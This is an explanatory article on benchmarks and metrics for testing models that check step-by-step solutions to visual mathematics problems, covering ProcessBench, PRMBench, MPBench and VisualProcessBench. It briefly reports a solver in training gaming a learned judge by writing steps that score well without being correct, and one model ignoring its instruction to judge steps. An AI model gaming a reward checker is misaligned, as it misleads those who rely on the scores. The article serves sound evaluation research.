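# Testing the checkers of step-by-step solutions to visual mathematics problems

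## Why check the steps when the answer can be checked?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Given a mathematics problem with a diagram, such a model (the solver) usually writes a step-by-step solution that ends with an answer. Another model (the checker) can then judge each step. Developers use checkers to choose among several solutions to the same problem and to provide rewards when they train solvers. Both uses go wrong if the checker approves bad steps or rejects good ones, so researchers test checkers by comparing their verdicts on individual steps with labels they trust. Most of these tests date from 2024 or later, and the best-known early ones used problems without pictures.

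### A right answer from a false step

Take a school geometry problem. In the picture, the segments AB and CD are parallel and BC joins them, with A and D on opposite sides of BC, so that the three segments look like a Z. The point E lies on BC, and a segment DE cuts off a triangle CDE. The text gives AB parallel to CD, CD = CE and an angle D of 74° in the triangle. The task is to find angle B. A correct solution runs like this:

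1. CD = CE, so angle CED equals angle D, which is 74°.
2. Angle C is 180° − 74° − 74° = 32°.
3. AB is parallel to CD, so angle B equals angle C.
4. Angle B is 32°.

Suppose another solver writes the same solution except for step 3, which reads "AB is parallel to DE, so angle B equals angle C". AB is not parallel to DE, because DE meets CD at D and the two cannot both be parallel to AB. Even if AB were parallel to DE, that would make angle B equal to angle BED, which is 106°, rather than to angle C. The solver has given a wrong reason for a correct equation, so the final answer is still 32°, and anyone who marks by the final answer passes both solutions.

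Even step 3, which is correct, depends on information found only in the picture. Angles B and C are equal because A and D lie on opposite sides of BC. If they were on the same side, angle B would be 148°, and the text does not rule that out. A claim about the picture that a step relies on is a visual premise, and a checker that cannot read the diagram cannot confirm it.

### Answers, steps and verdicts

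Researchers measure three different things with problems like this one, and it is easy to mix them up.

Scoring a solver's answers takes only an answer key. Both solutions get full marks.

To score a solver's steps, a person or a model reads the whole solution and marks each line. The false solution loses credit for step 3. The score still measures the solver, and if a model did the marking, the score is only as reliable as that model.

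Scoring a checker's verdicts on steps is called meta-evaluation. Here the solution is fixed and already has trusted labels, which mark step 3 as wrong. The checker reads the solution without seeing the labels. It fails the item if it approves all four steps, and it finds the error if it approves the first two and flags step 3. The solver's ability no longer matters, because its solution is used only to test the checker.

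The literature does not always separate benchmarks that score a solver's steps from those that test a model's ability to judge steps. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts benchmarks by whether they assess the answer, the process or an executable form of the solution that a program can verify. Its "process" group includes both MathVerse, which scores the steps that solvers write, and *MPBench* (2025), which tests the models that judge steps, so the same score means different things on the two. The instructions given to a model are a better guide to what is being tested than the benchmark's label. In *MAMath-Bench* (2026), one prompt tests a solver, with instructions to reason step by step and put a final answer in a box. Other prompts test a checker by supplying an existing solution in which the model must find the number of the first wrong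 step, or identify steps that are repeated, missing or out of order.

### What the steps add

Checking an answer against a key is easy and leaves little to argue about, so the case for checking the steps needs evidence. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models either on final answers alone or on human-written worked solutions. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems without pictures. The rates of wrong answers were 23.5% and 22.3%, so checking only the answers would have shown almost no difference between the two models. Among solutions with right answers, however, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of cases after answer-only training and in 11.4% after training on worked solutions. These step figures are rough. The 11.4% could be as low as 4.8%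 if both raters had to object, or as high as 18.0% if one objection was enough.

Uesato and colleagues cared about right answers with bad derivations because they are harder to filter out than wrong answers, which anyone with an answer key can remove. A student can also learn something false from such a derivation, such as "AB is parallel to DE." Outside a benchmark, there is often no answer key.

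The same study compared two kinds of trained checker. An outcome reward model learns from final answers and normally gives a whole solution one score; Uesato and colleagues credit the idea to Karl Cobbe and colleagues (2021). A process reward model, or PRM, learns from labels on steps and gives each step a score. An outcome reward model would learn from the false geometry solution as a correct example, because its answer of 32° matches the key. To train a PRM, Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect, so the labels for this solution would be correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect.

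In practice the PRM's advantage was small. Each checker helped to select from 96 sampled solutions per problem. With the outcome reward model, 14.8% of the selected answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% with the PRM. Among solutions with right answers, 4.4% and 3.5% had wrong steps, a difference well within the disagreement between raters. More surprisingly, the outcome model's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset, and it probably depends on how easy the problems are. If nearly every right answer comes from sound steps, learning to predict right answers is close to learning to recognise sound steps.

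### Where the checkers come from

Hunter Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step* and PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels. Human labels are expensive, so later projects such as Math-Shepherd produced them automatically. A solver finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the solver reaches the right answer. *PRO-Step* (2026) also includes GenPRM (2025) in this history, a checker that writes out its reasons before it labels a step.

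In the geometry problem, a solver that continues from "AB is parallel to DE, so angle B equals angle C" will very likely still reach the right answer, 32°, and the automatic method then gives the false step a good label. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem, which is that this method confuses a PRM with a value model. A value model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from the current step. A PRM is supposed to judge whether the step itself is correct, even when a wrong step is likely to lead to the right answer.

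A general-purpose model can also act as the checker without being trained for it, if it is given the problem and the solution and told to find the mistake. Such a checker is commonly called a critic model, as in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). A critic model can reason at length before giving a verdict and can explain what is wrong, whereas a standard PRM returns a number. GenPRM is somewhere between the two.

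*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the serious objection that a PRM is itself a learned judge. Such a judge is opaque, and a solver in training may learn to write steps that score well without being correct. Comparing an answer with a key follows a fixed rule, so persuasive wording can't get a wrong answer accepted. The paper proposes having programs check steps against declared rules instead, which is attractive where somebody can write the rules down. But to check "A and D lie on opposite sides of BC" in a scanned diagram, a program would first need a reliable reading of the picture. As long as learned checkers are used, somebody has to measure how often they are wrong.

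### Two tests without pictures

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 test items built from GSM8K and three harder collections that go up to Olympiad level. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, so the mistakes are natural errors, made while trying to solve a problem. The checker must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it are correct. In the false geometry solution, for example, step 4 gives the right number, but its justification no longer holds.

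Three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labeled each solution. If they disagreed, more joined, up to a total of five, until three gave the same verdict. About 30% of the solutions never received three matching verdicts and were dropped, which may have removed some of the hardest problems from the test. The annotators also confirmed that a right answer is a weaker guarantee of correct steps on hard problems than on easy ones, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on results from GSM8K.

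In December 2024, the best checker on ProcessBench was a prompted model, OpenAI's o1-mini, which averaged 87.9 out of 100. The open model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. The best PRM already available averaged 42.1, and its score fell from 70.8 on grade-school problems to 21.0 on the hardest set. Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and got 56.5. They suspected that the automatic labels used to train other PRMs were part of the problem, and Zhang and colleagues followed this up a month later. A PRM trained on 860,000 automatically labelled solutions averaged 40.1. When a language model labelled the same solutions by reading them, the score rose to 46.5. Training on the human labels gave 56.5 with less than a third as many samples.

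Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* to find out which mistakes a checker misses. To control the mistakes, they took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them with inserted errors of particular types, such as circular reasoning, a missing condition or a contradiction between steps. Together with a set of correct alternative solutions, the benchmark has 6,216 items in nine categories, with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers inspected a tenth of the items and accepted more than 92% of the changes as correct and reasonable. In early 2025, two prompted models tied for the highest model score at 68.8 (one of them, o1-mini, on a sample of 394 items), while people scored 83.8.

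PRMBench's most useful result for interpreting other tests is evidence of a bias towards approval. A PRM called ReasonEval-7B judged 95.5% of the correct steps correctly but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. Approving most steps can still give high accuracy, because the average solution in PRMBench has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. A checker that approved every step would be right about 84% of the time.

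### How to score a checker

That is why plain accuracy, the share of steps the checker judges correctly, is a poor measure here. Suppose a test has 100 steps, 30 of them wrong. The checker flags 10 steps, and 8 of those are wrong.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Correct steps | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The checker missed 22 of the 30 errors, but its accuracy still looks respectable at 76% because it was right on 8 + 68 of the 100 steps.

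Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, here 8/10 = 0.80. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the checker flags, here 8/30 = 0.27. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower value. For the wrong steps, it is 0.40.

We can do the same calculation for the correct steps. The checker approved 90 steps, of which 68 were correct, so its precision was 0.76. It approved 68 of the 70 correct steps, so its recall was 0.97. This gives an F1 of 0.85 for correct steps. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, (0.40 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.625, so wrong steps count for half of it even when they are rare.

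The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the labels, with both treated as yes-or-no variables. It multiplies the two kinds of right verdict, subtracts the product of the two kinds of mistake, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

MCC = (8 × 68 − 2 × 22) / √(10 × 90 × 30 × 70) ≈ 0.36

A perfect checker scores 1, and one whose verdicts have no relation to the labels scores 0. Some deliberately useless checkers on the same 100 steps show how the measures differ:

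| Checker | Accuracy | F1, wrong steps | F1, correct steps | Macro F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 76% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.625 | 0.36 |
| Approves every step | 70% | 0 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Flags every step | 30% | 0.46 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Flags half at random | 50% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0 |

For the two checkers that always give the same verdict, the MCC formula divides zero by zero, which by convention counts as 0. Approving every step loses only six points of accuracy. F1 on wrong steps alone has the opposite fault, because it ranks the checker that flags every step above the one in the example. Macro F1 ranks all four sensibly, but a coin-flipper still gets 0.48, so a score near 0.5 doesn't indicate skill.

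Papers also use these names loosely. *VisualPRM* (2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, a test of checkers on problems with pictures, where macro F1 is still used. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports macro F1 for each of the test's five source datasets, leaving out steps that annotators had labelled neutral, but gives the overall result as micro F1. Micro F1 usually means pooling the verdicts on both classes of step before calculating the score, which makes it identical to accuracy when there are two classes. For the checker above, micro F1 would be 0.76 instead of 0.625. PRMBench uses its own metric, PRMScore, which is a weighted sum of the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps.

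The "F1" of ProcessBench is different again because it counts solutions, not steps. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the checker correctly locates the first error in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts an error-free one. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels. On the hardest set, it accepted 95.0% of the error-free solutions but located the error in 4.0% of the flawed ones, so its F1 was 7.7, whereas an ordinary average would be 49.5.

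## What jobs is a checker tested on?

In ProcessBench and PRMBench, the checker reads a finished solution and judges its steps. Developers also need checkers to pick one of several finished solutions, or to help a solver choose its next step partway through a solution. Zhaopan Xu and colleagues built *MPBench* to test checkers on all three jobs, using problems with pictures. It has 9,745 items: 3,703 for judging steps, 2,468 for choosing a solution and 3,574 for choosing the next step.

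### Judging the steps

For this job, the checker receives the question, the picture, a complete solution and the correct final answer. Having the correct answer may help or mislead the checker. It gives every step a score from −1 (completely wrong) to +1 (completely correct), and a threshold turns the scores into verdicts. *MPBench* also instructs the checker to consider how efficient the solution is, so a correct but roundabout step can lose points.

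The task has two versions. In first-error identification, which ProcessBench uses, the checker names the earliest wrong step. In all-error identification, it marks every wrong step. The same checker can score well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a solution has ten steps, only step 7 is wrong, and the checker flags steps 2 and 7. It fails first-error identification because its earliest flag is on a correct step. The false alarm lowers its all-error score much less. F1 is 0.67 for the wrong steps and 0.94 for the correct ones, so macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.80 for this solution.

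Guessing is also much less successful at finding the first error. In *MPBench*, random guessing scores 50.0 on finding all errors and 9.1 on finding the first. Xu and colleagues describe macro F1 as the metric for both, but random verdicts would score far above 9.1 on it. The first-error score is probably the percentage of cases in which the checker picks the exact position, since 9.1% is one in eleven.

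Both versions require an absolute standard. The checker has to put the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable steps in the right place, not just rank one step below another.

### Choosing among five solutions

For the second job, the checker scores five solutions to the same problem, this time without being given the correct answer. *MPBench* then uses the scores to pick an answer in two ways. Best-of-N keeps the solution with the highest score. The other method is a weighted vote, though Xu and colleagues call it majority voting. It adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

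The two methods can disagree. Take the problem with the parallel lines AB and CD again, where angle B is 32°, and suppose a checker scores five solutions like this:

| Solution | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct throughout | 32° | 0.9 |
| 2. Puts A and D on the same side of BC | 148° | 0.6 |
| 3. Makes the same mistake in other words | 148° | 0.5 |
| 4. Relies on "AB is parallel to DE" | 32° | −0.1 |
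| 5. Takes angle B to be equal to angle D | 74° | 0.2 |

Best-of-N picks solution 1 and gets 32°. In the weighted vote, 32° has a total of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while 148° has 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and wins. But if A and D were on the same side of BC, 148° would be correct, and with the same scores the vote would be right and best-of-N wrong. One overrated solution can make best-of-N fail. A weighted vote can still reach the right answer in that case, but it is vulnerable when several solvers make the same mistake.

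Both methods first need a rule to combine the step scores into one score per solution. *MPBench* does not specify the rule. The choice of rule could change which solution wins, because a long solution with one terrible step may have a high mean score but a very low minimum.

A checker can choose well between solutions without finding a single wrong step. It could solve the problem itself and favour the solutions that reach the same answer. But its scores have to be comparable between solutions of different lengths and styles, which doesn't matter when it judges the steps of one solution.

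Comparable scores are harder to produce when the checker reads only one solution at a time. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, trained small multimodal models to score responses either separately or together. They tested how often the highest score went to the response that human annotators had ranked first out of four. On 240 questions about images, a checker built on Molmo2-4B chose that response 41.2% of the time when scoring separately and 52.5% when scoring together. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures were 49.6% and 58.8%. The training objectives also differed, so reading the responses together may not explain the whole gain. The questions also covered general image understanding and safety, and the response people preferred was not necessarily the most correct.

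### Choosing the next step

For the third job, the checker receives the problem, the steps so far and two candidates for the next step, and has to choose between them. It sees neither the final answer nor what would follow from each candidate. In the angle problem, the candidates might be "AB is parallel to CD, so angle B equals angle C" and the same statement with DE in place of CD. The checker has to recognise the mistake as soon as it appears, whereas a checker that judges a finished solution can notice that a later line contradicts an earlier one.

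In a real search, the checker would also need to judge whether a correct step helps solve the problem. "Angles CED and DEB add up to 180°" is a correct statement about the same picture, but it doesn't help the solver find angle B. *MPBench* hardly tests this, because each pair consists of a correct step and a wrong one, and the task is to recognise the error.

A newer method, *GPRM* (2026), supplies the missing continuation. The solver writes eight complete solutions that share the steps chosen so far. The checker scores the current step of each one together with everything that follows it, and the search keeps a step that the checker judges correct. The solver then repeats the process from that step. This makes choosing the next step more like judging a step in a finished solution, but the solver has to write many continuations that it will throw away.

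### How the items were made

*MPBench* takes its questions, correct answers and step-by-step reference solutions from M3CoT, a collection of multiple-choice questions with pictures in science, mathematics and commonsense reasoning. Xu and colleagues first removed vague and otherwise poor questions. For the step-judging task, they then had GPT-4o insert errors into the reference solutions. For the next-step task, GPT-4o matched each wrong step with its correct counterpart.

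The mistakes in the solutions for the second job come from a different source. Four models (versions of LLaVA, Qwen, GPT-4o and Gemini) each wrote three solutions per problem. Xu and colleagues picked one at random from each model and added the reference solution as a fifth candidate. When all four models' solutions were correct, the researchers substituted wrong ones where they could. A random choice succeeds 40.9% of the time, so on average about two of the five candidates are right.

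The candidates always include the reference solution, so the checker is never tested on a set in which every candidate is wrong, even though this can easily happen when a solver attempts a hard problem. The reference solution also comes from a different source than the other four, so a checker could select it for its style rather than its correctness.

The items then went through three filters. Scripts removed items in the wrong format, and GPT-4, guided by good and bad examples, removed items that made no sense. Gemini-1.5-pro then scored the steps. If its scores for correct and wrong steps differed by more than one point, the item might be too easy, so people reviewed it and removed it if necessary. The difficulty of the remaining items therefore depended partly on how well one 2024 model could tell correct steps from wrong ones.

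Finally, three annotators, a co-author of *MPBench* and two undergraduates, checked 300 items, 100 for each job. They judged whether the generated errors were plausible and really were errors, and agreed in more than 95% of cases. The sample is about 3% of the benchmark. Xu and colleagues warn that some error locations may still be wrong, especially in harder mathematics.

The examples chosen for publication have a more obvious problem. One item is about a cube whose faces are each painted red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that it can stand with four vertical faces of the same colour. The earlier steps give 20 suitable arrangements out of 64, so the correct next step gives 20/64 = 5/16. In the other candidate, GPT-4o wrote that the probability is "incorrectly stated as" 3/16 "instead of" 5/16, and added that this may cause confusion. The wording is enough to reject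 that step without knowing any mathematics. The picture also matters little, since it shows the text of the problem and its answer choices.

Other examples in *MPBench* also contain clues that give away the error. In the prompt for scoring solutions, a worked example of a wrong solution includes the phrase "By equating algebraic blunders". In the published example of step judging, the solution first explains that a cat is sitting in the shade to avoid the sun. The inserted error then describes the cat in the shade as "basking in the sun", so a checker can find the error without looking at the picture. *MPBench* doesn't report how many items contain such clues, which makes high scores hard to interpret.

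### Results against chance

*MPBench* appeared in March 2025, and the published version added results for two more models that July. Nearly all the checkers it tests are general-purpose models with two worked examples in their prompts. The table shows some of the results, and the overall score for Claude 3.7 has been recalculated.

| Checker | First error | All errors | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | Next step (F1) | Overall |
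|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9.1 | 50.0 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 50.0 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 74.4 | 85.3 | 62.2 | 84.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 50.8 | 71.8 | 85.8 | 66.4 | 77.0 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.8 | 74.9 | 82.2 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.8 | 65.2 | 81.6 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.8 | 51.3 | 85.2 | 50.6 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 22.2 | 49.1 | 47.1 | 33.3 | 45.5 | 31.3 |

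The overall score is the average of the scores for the three jobs, and each job's score is the average of its two metrics. Claude 3.7 scores 61.3, 76.1 and 67.8 on the three jobs, which average 68.4. The published table lists its overall score as 71.2, the same as GPT-4o's, but Claude is actually almost three points behind.

The row for InternVL2.5-38B has several errors. Its published overall score is 49.7, but the three job scores beside it average 46.4. Those job scores also don't match their own columns, and recalculating from the columns gives an overall score of 47.0. The model supposedly has the highest score for finding the first error (55.3) and the lowest for finding all errors (28.2, far below chance), so it is safest not to draw conclusions from this row.

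The next-step score averages F1 with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If a checker picks exactly one step from every pair, each mistake produces one false alarm and one missed error, so F1 equals the share of correct picks and MCC equals 2 × F1 − 1. For GPT-4o's F1 of 84.7, the formula gives an MCC of 69.4, and the table has 69.5. All the complete rows fit the formula to within rounding, except those of Claude 3.7 and InternVL2.5-38B. For the rows that fit, MCC adds no information to F1, but averaging the two means that one more correct pick in every hundred pairs raises the score for this job by 1.5 points rather than 1.

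GPT-4o came out ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash overall only because it was much better at choosing the next step (77.1 against 55.8). Gemini did slightly better at judging steps (64.4 against 62.8) and at choosing solutions (75.9 against 73.7). Xu and colleagues conclude that guiding a search demands a stronger model. GPT-4o had also written the wrong next steps itself, which may have made them easier for it to recognise. But it had inserted the errors for step judging too, and had no such lead there.

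*MPBench* is meant for process reward models (PRMs), but it has results for only one model trained as a PRM, VisualPRM, and only on best-of-N. VisualPRM scored 83.0, a little below Qwen2-VL-7B, which was not trained as a PRM. A prompted model can also score low because it doesn't do the task it was given. The reasoning model QVQ-72B-preview scored just 41.8 overall. Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VLRMBench*, tested the same model on similar tasks and found that it often ignored the instruction to judge the steps and solved the problem instead.

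### Mathematics is the smallest part

Only 1,128 of the 9,745 items are mathematics, or 11.6%. Science accounts for 6,015, so the overall scores depend mainly on questions about things like food webs and the properties of objects. *MPBench* breaks down the scores by subject for three models:

| Job | Chance | GPT-4o: science / maths | Gemini 2.0 Thinking: science / maths | Qwen2-VL-7B: science / maths |
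|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging steps | 29.6 | 63.1 / 46.3 | 67.3 / 38.2 | 29.0 / 29.2 |
| Choosing a solution | 40.9 | 75.7 / 68.6 | 77.8 / 72.7 | 66.3 / 68.5 |
| Choosing the next step | 25.0 | 77.8 / 70.0 | 53.1 / 42.9 | 29.3 / 24.3 |

The two stronger models drop most when judging steps. GPT-4o loses 17 points and Gemini loses 29, which leaves Gemini less than nine points above chance. The mathematics part of this job has 322 items, enough to take drops of this size seriously but not small differences between models. The stretched scale exaggerates GPT-4o's fall from 77.8 to 70.0 in choosing the next step. It picks the right step in about 80% of pairs instead of 85%.

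Qwen2-VL-7B judged mathematical steps no better than a random scorer, yet it chose mathematical solutions as well as GPT-4o did. The chance figures are for the whole benchmark and may differ somewhat for mathematics alone.

### Early and late errors

Errors in *MPBench* solutions occur most often at step 4. The models generally did worse at choosing between two next steps when the choice came later in a solution. How well they judged steps depended less on the position of the error, and sometimes improved towards the end.

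Xu and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate during a search, or that the number of possible paths grows. Neither explanation fits these items well, because the checker always chooses between two options and the earlier steps in the published example are correct. A simpler possibility is that late choices come from longer problems, where the checker has more to keep track of. When it judges a finished solution, it can compare a late step with the answer it was given, which might explain why late errors are no harder to find.

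Judging steps also seems to get harder as solutions get longer. Ruan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's F1 fell from 77.8 on solutions of up to ten steps to 68.6 on those with more than fifteen.

### Judging steps and choosing solutions are different skills

According to *MPBench*, models that judge steps well also tend to choose next steps well, while the link between judging steps and choosing solutions is weaker. The published table supports this. Across the 13 models with complete results, judging steps correlates at about 0.80 with choosing the next step and about 0.64 with choosing a solution. These figures are rough because there are so few models and several belong to the same families.

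The gap is clearer in individual models. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 6.8 at finding the first error, which is worse than chance, but its best-of-N score of 85.2 was nearly the same as GPT-4o's. This could be partly because the reference solution is always present and some wrong solutions contain clues. The weighted vote is harder, since one high score for the reference solution may not be enough, and Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 50.6 on it. Every model with results for both methods did worse on the weighted vote than on best-of-N.

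Ruan and colleagues found a similar split in a separate test from March 2025. They started with 1,000 solutions that reached the right answer, more than half of them to mathematics problems, and had three volunteers with doctoral-level training review them. GPT-4o then inserted errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were close at judging steps, with F1 scores of 73.7 and 70.8. But GPT-4o scored the better of two solutions higher in 58.4% of cases, while Claude did so in 82.2%.

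That comparison needs caution because a tie counts as a failure, and in about a third of the pairs the worse solution has redundant text but no mistake. A checker that scores only correctness could reasonably give both solutions in such a pair the same score. The order of the solutions also affected the scores. Llama-3.2-11B scored the better solution higher in 52.8% of cases when that solution came first and in 8.4% when it came second. Ruan and colleagues therefore ran both orders and added the scores for their main results.

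In another test of judging unfinished work, the checker reads only the first few steps and predicts whether the final answer will be right. This task is closer to a value model's job than to a PRM's. GPT-4o was correct 76.0% of the time and Claude 75.1%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Checkers can also be tested on explaining and correcting errors, which *MPBench* leaves out. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was about a point behind GPT-4o at judging steps, but its explanations of errors won 74.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o's. When the two models' corrected solutions were compared, 77.0% of the comparisons were ties.

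### Scores from newer models

The newest models in the *MPBench* table date from early 2025. The project page has no leaderboard, and its only news item, from March 2025, is a notice that the data and code will be available soon. Results for newer models come from other tests, which cover only some of the same jobs.

Claude Opus 5.5 did well at finding the first error in solutions to problems without pictures. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used it to judge 200 ProcessBench solutions, half from GSM8K and half from the harder MATH collection. Opus 5.5 located the error exactly in 85 of 100 flawed solutions, came within one step in 94, and accepted 97 of 100 sound solutions. By ProcessBench's formula, that gives an F1 of about 90.6. This score isn't directly comparable with o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024, because o1-mini's average includes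 Olympiad problems. Opus 5.5 also had the reference solution, so it could look for where the two solutions diverged.

In *MAMath-Bench*, GPT-5.4 and other 2026 models had to find the one flaw inserted into each of 203 solutions. A checker gets credit only if it names both the place and the type of flaw. Several models were very accurate when the flaw was a wrong calculation. Because every solution has a flaw, the test can't measure whether a checker would reject a sound one.

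The closest recent results on choosing among several responses come from Yang and colleagues in April 2026, who tested models on the general questions about images described above. GPT-5 picked the annotators' favourite out of four responses in 87.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71.2%, against 25% by chance. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also written some of the responses, so a bias towards their own responses may have affected their scores.

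## Can checkers find the wrong steps in solutions that models really wrote?

*MPBench* tests step judging with errors that GPT-4o inserted, some of which are easy to spot. In ordinary use, a checker has to find errors that models make on their own. VisualProcessBench tests this on problems with pictures. It came out in March 2025 in the same paper as VisualPRM, a PRM with 8 billion parameters, and the developers of later multimodal PRMs have kept using it.

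### Four solvers and thirteen annotators

The benchmark has 2,866 solutions: 870 by GPT-4o, 865 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 825 by QVQ-72B-Preview and 306 by InternVL2.5-78B. *VisualPRM* also lists Gemini 2.0 Flash as a solver, but the other four account for all 2,866. The questions come from five other benchmarks. Four of these (MathVerse, MathVision, DynaMath and WeMath) are about mathematics and account for 91% of the solutions. The rest of the solutions are to questions from MMMU, which covers many subjects, including art. In *MPBench*, by contrast, mathematics is the smallest part.

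Thirteen annotators, all with at least a university degree, labelled the 26,950 steps in three days. They saw the question, the picture, the correct answer and each step of the solution. They marked 16,585 steps as correct, 7,691 as wrong and 2,674 as neutral. A neutral step, such as "let's analyze the terms", contains no reasoning or adds no information, and doesn't count towards the score.

Each annotator checked about 73 solutions a day for three days, which allows only six or seven minutes per solution in an eight-hour day. Knowing the answers helped, as did being able to skip questions they didn't understand. The researchers also reviewed about a tenth of each batch and sent the batch back if they found mistakes. This is still a lighter check than in ProcessBench, where three annotators had to give the same verdict.

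The average solution has 9.4 steps, and 2.7 of them are wrong. Errors become more common after the first three steps, probably because harder problems take more steps.

### Why the test asks for every error

ProcessBench stops at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. *VisualPRM* makes the case for continuing, which is that newer solvers sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose a solver working on the problem with the parallel lines AB and CD writes this:

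1. CD = CE, so angle CED is 74°.
2. Angle C is 32°.
3. AB is parallel to DE, so angle B equals angle C.
4. Wait, the problem says that AB is parallel to CD, not DE.
5. A and D are on opposite sides of BC, so angle B equals angle C, which is 32°.

If a solution makes an error in step 3 and then corrects it, so that steps 4 and 5 are valid, first-error identification only requires a checker to name step 3. A checker that also rejected steps 4 and 5 would still get full marks. VisualProcessBench uses all-error identification, so the checker has to flag step 3 and approve steps 4 and 5. This is closer to how developers use PRMs, since they often average the scores of all the steps to score a solution. A checker that rejects valid steps after an early error will therefore underrate solvers that correct themselves.

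The objection to this task is that annotators must decide how to label a sound step that relies on an earlier mistake. One published item asks for the largest sum of two numbers made from the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The solver chooses 54 and 32, adds them correctly and answers 86, although 53 + 42 gives 95. The annotators marked the choice of numbers as wrong, the addition as correct and the final answer as wrong. These labels are reasonable, but another careful annotator might also mark the addition as wrong because it adds the wrong numbers. The published definitions of the three labels don't settle the question. A checker that analyzes the solution correctly can therefore still lose points for following a different convention.

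Whether a PRM is trained on every step seems to matter less. VisualPRM scored 62.0 after training on all steps and 61.6 after training only on those up to the first error.

### What a checker gets for approving everything

The score is macro F1. Excluding the neutral steps leaves 24,276, of which 68.3% are correct. A checker that approved every step would have a precision of 0.683 and a recall of 1 on the correct steps, which gives an F1 of about 0.81. Its F1 on the wrong steps would be 0, so its macro F1 would be about 0.41, as in the earlier example with 100 steps.

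The published score for random guessing is 50.0, but tossing a coin for each step would give about 48. Random guessing scores highest, at 50, when it approves 68.3% of the steps, which is the share that are correct.

These were some of the results in March 2025, with the first row calculated from the label counts:

| Checker | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Approves every step | 40.6 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 44.4 |
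| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 |
| VisualPRM | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 |

Macro F1 is easier to understand when converted into the share of wrong steps found. Suppose a checker flags exactly as many steps as are wrong. With a macro F1 of 50, it would find 32% of the wrong steps. With GPT-4o's score it would find 46%, and with VisualPRM's 48%. In each case, more than half of its flags would be false alarms. A real checker may flag more or fewer steps, but the best checkers of early 2025 were still far from reliable.

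Most of the open models performed close to chance. The researchers read these models' verdicts and found that the models tended to comment favourably on the steps and approve most of them. InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of only 19.2 on wrong steps. Its F1 on correct steps was 76.8, which is lower than it would have scored by approving every step.

Besides a bias towards approval, InternVL2.5-8B seems to have had little ability to tell wrong steps from correct ones. If both of its F1 scores come from all the steps pooled together, they imply that it flagged about 3,140 steps, of which about 1,040 were actually wrong. It would then have flagged 13.5% of the wrong steps and 12.7% of the correct ones. If it were stricter but no better at telling them apart, it would mostly produce more false alarms. The 78B version, with almost ten times as many parameters, scored only 4.6 points higher.

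A PRM returns a probability that each step is correct, so its developers can correct a bias towards approval by raising the cut-off. VisualPRM's official cut-off is 0.85, so it rejects even a step that it rates 80% likely to be correct. Raising the cut-off works only if wrong steps usually get lower scores than correct ones.

### More wrong steps in the training data

Training clearly helps models find wrong steps. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that PRM training raised a 7B model's score by 7.6 points and a 3B model's by 16. The trained 3B model did about as well as GPT-4o. The only mathematics in the training data was elementary, and the rest was general questions about images and abstract puzzles, so some skill at finding errors carries over to harder problems.

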